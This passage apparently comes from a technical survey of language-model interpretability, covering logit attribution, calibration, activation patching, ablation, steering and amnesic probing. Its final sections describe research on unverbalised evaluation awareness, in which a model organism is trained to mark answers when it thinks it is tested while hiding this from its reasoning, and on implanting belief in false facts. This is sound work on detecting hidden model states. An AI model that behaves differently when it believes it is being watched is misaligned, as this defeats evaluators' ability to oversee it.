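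The approximation may still identify the right components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared a similar projection with effects measured through the normalisation, and the results differed mainly in size. Ranking components is therefore safer than claiming that one head supplied 75 per cent of the preference for "trumpet".

Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects. If an early head copies information about Miles Davis to the token "the" and a later feed-forward network uses it to raise the logit of "trumpet", the method credits the later network and may give the early head no credit, although the answer depended on it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later heads can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, so even the sign of the early head's attribution can be wrong. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability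 Scale?* (2023) found a component in DeepMind's Chinchilla that affected multiple-choice answers mainly through later heads. Measuring such effects requires interventions, which are harder to interpret when later layers compensate for the change.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A probability of 0.84 for "trumpet" looks like a statement of confidence. It deserves that reading only if the model is calibrated, which means that answers with a probability of about 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

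$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. They measured each model's confidence from its logits for the answer letters A, B, C and D on MMLU questions.

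| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. The training itself raised the expected calibration error by an average of 0.13, and putting the questions in a chat format added another 0.03.

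Reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, a common way to train reasoning models, can make this worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training increases overconfidence, and that the models it evaluated on mathematics had ECEs above 0.3. Benchmark scoring is another likely cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

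Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each assistant a question with a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct and measured the probability of "true". That probability was 0.16 higher on average when the prompt presented the answer as the assistant's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Since the question and answer were unchanged, the difference can't reflect better evidence for the answer.

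### One answer in several wordings

Token probabilities can also understate a model's confidence in an answer that has several wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which mean the same thing but split the probability. If "computer" and "PC" each have a probability of 0.3 and "television" has 0.4, "television" is the most probable word even though the two words for a computer total 0.6.

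This can change a multiple-choice prediction only if enough probability falls outside the listed options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and all unlisted wordings together have 0.1, adding the whole 0.1 to the second option would raise it only to 0.4, still below the first.

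For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. If $B(z)$ is the meaning of reply $z$ to question $x$, the probability of meaning $k$ is

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\, B(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

The study used 50 sampled replies per question, grouped by meaning, because listing every possible reply is infeasible. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one answer. In more than 650 evaluations on general knowledge and mathematics, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters.

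Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining produces this calibration as a by-product. If a model gives its main answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, moving some probability to other answers would lower its training loss. Pretraining should therefore correct the error, provided that the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. Training on human preferences does not reward the same correction. In a family of models based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers, but not after further training on preferences.

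Step-by-step reasoning violates the condition in a different way, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working it out. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) presents repeated sampling as a remedy for overconfident tokens. In its example, a small model answers "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples give D, A, B, D and C, whose entropy is 1.92 bits. The two figures can't describe the same choice, since a token with nearly all the probability would almost certainly appear in all five samples. The sampling may have used a higher temperature, or earlier words in each reply may have settled the letter before the model wrote it. If the earlier words settled it, the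 entropy at "D" would measure only how predictable the letter was after those words.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability shows how strongly a model favours an answer, not why. A model could give "trumpet" a probability of 0.84 because the prompt names Miles Davis or because the word appeared two sentences earlier, and the logits might be identical in both cases.

A researcher can learn more by changing the prompt and measuring the logits again. If replacing "Miles Davis" with the pianist "Bill Evans" changes the logit of "trumpet" minus the logit of "piano" from 2 to −3, the name affected the prediction. If the difference falls only to 0.5, "trumpet" is still more probable than "piano", and a researcher who looked only at the top word would miss the effect.

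## The view that only interventions can explain a decision

Researchers with the strictest standard of explanation argue that a readout of an internal signal gives only a correlation, and that explaining why a model chose a word requires testing how changing the signal affects that word. Changing "Miles Davis" to "Bill Evans" in a prompt can show that the name affects the prediction, but not which hidden states or attention heads carried the effect, so these researchers make similar changes inside the model.

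Suppose a probe finds "jazz" in the hidden state at the word "the" every time Llama then outputs "trumpet". The model may be using "jazz" to choose "trumpet", or the name "Miles Davis" may produce both separately. If a researcher removes the "jazz" information and the logit of "trumpet" doesn't change, the model probably didn't need that information to choose "trumpet".

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the field's move from visualising attention to intervening on heads as a change from observing correlations to testing causes, though they still value heatmaps as a source of hypotheses. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, distinguish reading an internal state, which shows what the model represents, from changing it, which shows what the model uses. Before building their teaching tool, they had 13 philosophy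 graduate students try the logit lens, and several asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that even researchers who find features with sparse autoencoders often use interventions to judge whether those features are meaningful.

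### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching copies an internal signal from one run of a model into another. It needs two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one and the Colosseum prompt is the altered one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

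1. Run the clean prompt and save the internal signals.
2. Run the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one signal with its saved value from the clean run and let every later step use the replacement.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. This can take some care, since Llama 3.1 70B's tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

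The usual metric is a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the altered run and 2.0 in the patched run. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.75$$

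The patch recovers 75 per cent of the effect of changing the landmark, but this doesn't mean that the component supplies 75 per cent of the answer. The scores of different components need not add up to 100 per cent, because one component may only pass on what another has computed.

When the prompts differ in a single token, some scores follow from the architecture alone. Patching the embedding of that token always scores 1 because it makes the two inputs identical. Patching the final hidden state at the last position also scores 1 because the next-token logits depend only on that state. The informative results come from the layers in between, where the effect moves from the landmark's position to the end of the prompt.

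In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" into the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's top answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens ranked "France" first in that state and "Paris" third, so its top word would not have predicted the new answer.

Recordings of the first two runs would show many differences between the hidden states for the two landmarks, but not which of those differences affect the answer. Finding that out requires the third, patched run. Because that run is a new computation, it needs either a local copy of the weights or a service such as NDIF that runs interventions on open models.

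Testing every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients, so it is least reliable when the replacement activation differs a lot from the original.

### Restoring and disrupting an answer

The procedure above restores the clean answer by copying a clean signal into the altered run. A researcher can also copy an altered signal into the clean run to see whether it disrupts the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these are different tests, because the first shows whether a signal is sufficient to restore the answer and the second shows whether it is necessary to keep it.

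They illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C, which determines the output.

| What C needs | Effect of restoring A alone | Effect of disrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | None | Breaks the answer |
| Either A or B | Restores the answer | None |

A researcher who only restores signals can miss components that work together, and one who only disrupts them can miss components that can replace each other.

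Restoring a late component can also bring back the model's answer without revealing the earlier components involved. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the altered prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, because that output already includes the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Disrupting either component in the clean run lowers the logit of "Prize", so this test reveals both.

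An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed signal. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component, so a researcher can tell whether a head affects the logits directly or through another head.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a signal or replaces it with an uninformative value, and the choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Suppose a head adds 2.5 to the logit difference on one prompt, an average of 2.0 over many prompts, and −1.0 on a particular other prompt. Leaving aside its effects on later components, the results would be:

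| Replacement for the head's output | Change in logit difference | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros (zero ablation) | −2.5 | Does the answer depend on the head's output at all? |
| Its average output (mean ablation) | −0.5 | Does it depend on what the head adds for this prompt in particular? |
| Its output on another prompt (resampling ablation) | −3.5 | How does the answer change if the head responds to a different prompt? |

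Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspect that this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but what it keeps depends on which prompts are averaged. If every prompt repeats a name, the average still encodes that a name was repeated.

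Head ablation can also target a head's attention weights instead of its output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives every permitted position the same weight, so the fourth token attends to itself and each of the three tokens before it with a weight of 0.25. The head still passes on information, but its weights no longer favor some positions over others. Unlike removing the output, which tests whether the whole head matters, this tests only whether its selection of positions does.

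Steering pushes a hidden state in a chosen direction, often the difference between two averages:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average hidden state for prompts with some property, such as formal language, $\mu_0$ is the average for prompts without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The swaps along Jacobian-lens directions are similar but more selective edits.

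Steering tests whether a direction can change the output, which people need to know if they want to control a model. Kadem and Zheng report that Basile and colleagues (2025) reduced toxic output by 34 to 51 per cent across benchmarks by suppressing 32 attention heads linked to toxic language. But a direction that makes text formal when a researcher adds it may have played no part in an earlier formal answer.

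### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In the best-known study of this kind, Wang and colleagues combined these tests to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by an average of 3.56, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

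They started at the logits and worked backwards. For each head, they used path patching to replace its direct effect on the logits with its effect in a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers mattered much. Three of them, which they called Name Movers, attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raised the logit of whichever name they attended to. Two other heads lowered the logit of the correct name. Kadem and Zheng describe one of the Name Movers, head 9 in layer 9, as suppressing the answer, which contradicts the original result.

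Wang and colleagues then investigated why the Name Movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching into the Name Movers' queries and identified four earlier heads. When they replaced the signals from those heads, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads depended on others that detect the repeated name, mainly by recording where it first appeared. Together, the heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the one that remains.

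The full explanation involves 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, the researchers mean-ablated all the other heads, and the remaining ones kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They also predicted that if the model rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" would cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model chose the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. As a control, they repeated "John" instead, and the error rate was 0.4 per cent.

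This is much stronger evidence than an attention heatmap, but the explanation is incomplete. A smaller set of heads, without two of the seven groups, did about as well on the 87 per cent test, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original difference of 3.56. The explanation also covers only attention heads, although removing all the feed-forward networks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

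### Prompt pairs and metrics

One objection is that patching results depend on how the researcher sets up the test. Zhang and Nanda repeated part of the GPT-2 study by patching one head at a time. When they altered the second "John", they detected at most one of the three Name Movers. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they detected all three in nearly every version of the test.

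The results also depend on how the prompt is altered. Earlier work added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and found that facts relied heavily on feed-forward networks in the early-to-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with noise, but it nearly disappeared when they replaced the subject with another real subject. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

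One reply to this view is that the choice of prompts limits what an intervention can explain. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Patching therefore explains why the model answered "Germany" rather than "America", but not everything that led to "Germany".

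Differences in results that come from the choice of metric are harder to defend. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" raises its probability from 0.27 to 0.73, but if the probability starts at 0.002, it rises only to about 0.015. Probability can also miss a component that works against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered run, so a patch that made the name less likely could lower that average by at most 0.03. The logit difference revealed a head that did this.

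Both papers therefore recommend logit differences, but these can also mislead. In the Paris example, a patch could damage the model so badly that it no longer prefers either city. The logit difference would then rise from −1.0 to 0, giving a score of 25 per cent even though the patch had restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits and comparing several metrics.

### Self-repair

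Later parts of a model can compensate for an ablated component. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated, including some that behaved differently when the Name Movers were working. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour after ablating whole layers of attention heads.

A small ablation effect is weak evidence that the model didn't use a component. Ablation shows whether the model can manage without the component, but other components may compensate for its removal even if the model relied on it in the original run.

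Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components replace about 70 per cent of the lost effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit difference, ablating it would then reduce the difference by only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but ablating them still had a small, noticeable effect. Ablation may therefore still reveal important heads, but it will underestimate their effects, and a minor head's effect could easily become too small to distinguish from noise.

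Researchers can reduce the problem by also measuring a head's direct effect on the logits. Path patching revealed the Name Movers because it changed only their direct contribution to the logits and left the inputs to later heads unchanged. If a head's direct effect is large but its ablation effect is small, self-repair is a likely reason, and researchers can test this by ablating the head and its suspected backups together.

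### States that the model never reaches by itself

An intervention can also create a hidden state that no real prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens. Suppose each natural state is a pair of numbers, and these states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. In real models, they found that steering-style patches, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and trained edits all moved hidden states away from their natural distribution.

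Some of these changes are harmless because later layers do not use them. Others may activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses, so the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Random noise appears to disturb GPT-2 in a related way. On normal prompts, the Name Mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads attended almost equally to the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

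Defenders of patching answer that replacement states should come from similar, natural prompts. This helps, but a state that is natural at its own position can still form an unnatural combination with the states around it. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps trained edits closer to natural states, and in a model with seven billion parameters the edits worked as well as they did without it. They present this as a first step, because the penalty reduces harmless and harmful deviations alike.

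Another approach is to flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score outputs during training, measures how far a patched signal lies from the average natural one, allowing for normal variation. It marks a patch as potentially harmful if this distance exceeds a threshold and the patch has a sizeable effect.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives reason to doubt such distance checks. Liu and Chen built hidden pathways into four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, that stayed inactive on every test prompt. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.82 in one test but 0.32 in another. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural state did worse than chance for every model.

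In a better check, Liu and Chen restricted neurons after the intervention to the ranges they take in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

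The researchers then applied the check to the original models, without the added pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions looked suspicious. In one demanding test on Qwen2.5-7B, they trained an edit to change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, but barred it from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. About 30 per cent of the successful edits depended on unusual activity in later layers. This doesn't prove that Qwen2.5-7B has hidden pathways, and the low figures for the other models don't rule them out, since the check misses many unusual combinations. But the results suggest that edits trained to produce a particular answer need more scrutiny than signals copied from a similar prompt.

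### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where patching locates a fact in a model is also a good place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject's embeddings and then restores internal signals from the clean run. They then used ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward network, to replace the correct answer with a false one.

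Tracing did not predict where editing would work. The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Over all the layers tested, layer choice alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

One possible reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain. At layer 6, it achieved on average 99 per cent of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

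"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model in a particular run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute, because the residual stream accumulates information over many layers.

This leaves the tracing results intact, but it weakens a common way of confirming them. Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that location and showing that the output changes. If edits at many other layers would have worked equally well, the successful edit adds little support.

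## Whether the model uses what can be read from it

A toy model with two numbers in its hidden state shows why a decodable property need not affect the output. Suppose the first number, $h_1$, is 1 if the prompt names a trumpeter and −1 if it names a pianist. The second, $h_2$, is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement. The output depends only on the first:

$$z_{\text{trumpet}} - z_{\text{piano}} = 3h_1$$

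For a question about a trumpeter, the hidden state is (1, 1) and the logit difference is 3. A probe on $h_2$ distinguishes questions from statements every time. But setting $h_2$ to zero leaves the difference at 3, so the model doesn't use $h_2$ to choose between the two words.

Erasing information that the model uses can also leave its output unchanged. Suppose both numbers are 1 for a trumpeter and 0 for anyone else, and the logit difference is $3\max(h_1, h_2)$. For a trumpeter, erasing either number alone leaves the difference at 3, while erasing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who erased only one would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the musician's instrument. Self-repair has the same effect in real models.

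### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's hidden states, then removed the direction $w$ that the classifier relied on:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Other directions may encode the same property, so they trained a new classifier on the altered states, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word.

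Any damage to a hidden state can lower accuracy, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the model back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could account for the drop.

The table gives the results, as percentages, when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. BERT's accuracy before any erasure was 94 per cent.

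| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased | Word accuracy, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11 | 76 | 7 | 12 | 74 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13 | 90 | 12 | 56 | 93 |
| Broad part of speech | 32 | 92 | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| Type of name | 86 | 94 | 83 | 93 | 96 |
| Start of a phrase | 59 | 85 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
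| End of a phrase | 59 | 83 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect phrase boundaries in BERT well above chance, but erasing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, erasing the boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task.

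Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for the task. They print the rank correlation as 8.5, which is impossible, but the figures in their table give a correlation of about −0.09 between probe accuracy and the accuracy the model loses when the property is removed. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only six properties and ignores how easy each is to guess. If probe accuracy is measured as the gain over guessing the most common label, the correlation is 0.77. That figure is no more reliable, since removing properties with more labels also meant removing more directions from the hidden states. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model can leave a decodable property unused.

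Information erased from one layer can also reappear in later ones. After Elazar and colleagues erased the broad part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing 6 to 13 points of accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may rebuild the property from what remains.

### A more precise way to erase a property

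INLP can remove far more than the property it targets. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They needed 779 projections to erase grammatical role, although a hidden state in this version of BERT has only 768 numbers. They compared INLP with two methods that remove about one direction per label. Mean projection removes the difference between the average hidden state for a label and the average for all other labels. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while changing the hidden state as little as possible.

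| Property erased | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 9% | 5% | 79% | 87% |
| Detailed part of speech | 15% | 5% | 65% | 71% |
| Broad part of speech | 73% | 90% | 87% | 90% |

For the first two properties, random damage hurt BERT more than INLP did, so the INLP result could not show that BERT used them. With the newer methods, removing an equal number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 per cent, so the drops from erasing a property are much better evidence that BERT uses it. These drops are also much smaller; for example, erasing grammatical role lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with the 87 that Elazar and colleagues had measured. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

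Even a precise method can remove the wrong information if two properties usually occur together. In the first toy model, suppose 90 per cent of questions concern trumpeters and 90 per cent of statements concern pianists. The difference between the average question and the average statement is (1.6, 2), which has a component along $h_1$. Removing that direction changes (1, 1) to about (0.12, −0.10), and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.37. The model would appear to use the distinction between questions and statements, although its output never depends on that distinction. Restoring the question and statement labels might not expose the mistake, since a retrained output layer could use them to predict the instrument.

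### Comparing signals in vision-language models

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) compared attention, hidden states and ablations as guides to whether an answer is correct. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, mainly on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. They also ran tests on counting, spatial relations, general questions about images and reading text in images.

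Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between how concentrated a model's attention was on parts of an image and whether its answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with the entropy of the attention weights and 0.001 with the number of separate areas that received high attention. People nevertheless often trust an answer more if a heatmap shows attention concentrated on one part of the image. The table compares several signals on POPE by AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

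| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of attention | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Best hidden-state probe | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The attention weights still mattered to the answers. When the researchers masked the 30 per cent of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Masking an equal number of other patches would show how much of the drop came from losing part of the image, regardless of attention. A model can depend on the patches it attends to and still misinterpret them, so the two results are consistent. A classifier given attention from all 32 of LLaVA's layers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725, so the attention patterns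 contain some information about correctness that simple measures of concentration miss.

The probe and ablation results conflict more sharply. Qwen2-VL had the most accurate probe, but zeroing the ten hidden-state entries most important to that probe did not change the model's accuracy. Zeroing 2,000 of the 3,584 entries at random raised the model's accuracy from 55 to 57 per cent. In LLaVA, zeroing the five entries most important to the probe lowered the model's accuracy from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent, while zeroing five random entries had no effect.

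Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates the relevant information in a few entries, while the other two models spread it across many. The evidence is weak. The LLaVA test used 200 questions, so the 2-point drop in accuracy amounts to four answers, and the tests on the other models used only 100. If the questions were yes-or-no, Qwen2-VL's starting accuracy of 55 per cent was already close to chance and could not fall much. One caption in the paper reports large effects from single entries, but the text says that no single entry changed accuracy by more than half a point.

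The probes may also rely on a shortcut. If models make more mistakes on cluttered images, a probe could predict errors by detecting clutter, even if the model has no internal record that its answer is likely to be wrong.

### A test for unspoken evaluation awareness

Researchers who use a lens to find a model's unspoken thoughts rarely know whether the thoughts were there. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the answer would be known. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but this can mislead. The paper cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5 compared with 12.5 per cent),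 but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3 compared with 11.0 per cent).

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. Donnelly and colleagues made one by training Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the section sign, §, to their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning while still adding the sign to its answers.

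How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the model was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 per cent of answers by default, 94 per cent when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and none when it was told that it was not. The label is narrower than it sounds, because the sign tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had described as test questions (τ = 0.42), but not on those where Qwen had suspected the user of testing it (τ = −0.09).

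The researchers then tried to predict the sign from hidden states, using methods they had fitted to the original model. They tested probes, the J-lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
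|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with test cues) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None was reliable, and these figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used the same results to choose the best of ten probes and 22 J-lens readouts. The BBH scores are also hard to interpret because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

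Donnelly and colleagues found that a direction earlier work had derived by contrasting evaluation prompts with deployment prompts could change the model's behaviour but not predict it. On Triggers, steering towards evaluation raised the rate of the sign from 4.8 to 45.7 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. As a probe on the same prompts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.44, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

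These results show that a lens can miss information that affects the output, even when the cues in the prompt are obvious. Evaluation awareness may still be readable, because the model may have recognised some tests only later, during its reasoning, and its training may have changed the hidden states in ways that methods fitted to the original model miss. Donnelly and colleagues also studied only one model organism, and the sign is a proxy for awareness.

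### Looking for signs of disbelief

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the J-lens to study Qwen3-8B after training it to treat any statement inside a special tag in the prompt as true. The training used synthetic documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false. Given the false statement that Apple was founded in 1995, the trained model calculated the company's age from that date without objecting.

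A model can act on a statement without believing it, so Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese, among the top ten J-lens readings. At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per reading for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false statements and 0.010 for true ones.

The lens passed two checks that a broken lens would probably have failed, so the near-zero readings inside the tag are a real effect of training. A new lens fitted to the trained model gave the same result. When the prompt contained false statements without the tag, the trained model still produced some readings of falsity, about 0.3 compared with 1.7 for the original model.

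They are still weak evidence that the model believed the statements. The word list did not include terms such as "hypothetical" or "pretend", so it could miss a model that was only pretending to believe them. More fundamentally, the J-lens measures what a hidden state tends to make a model say. Training a model to write as if a statement were true could weaken the link between its doubts and words such as "false" without removing the doubts. Fitting a new lens would not help, because it would measure the weakened link.

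The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the method is to find something that is there. Suppose $\pi$ is the probability of hidden disbelief before the test, and $d$ is the chance that the lens would detect it. If the lens never gives a false alarm, the probability after a negative result is

$$P(\text{disbelief} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

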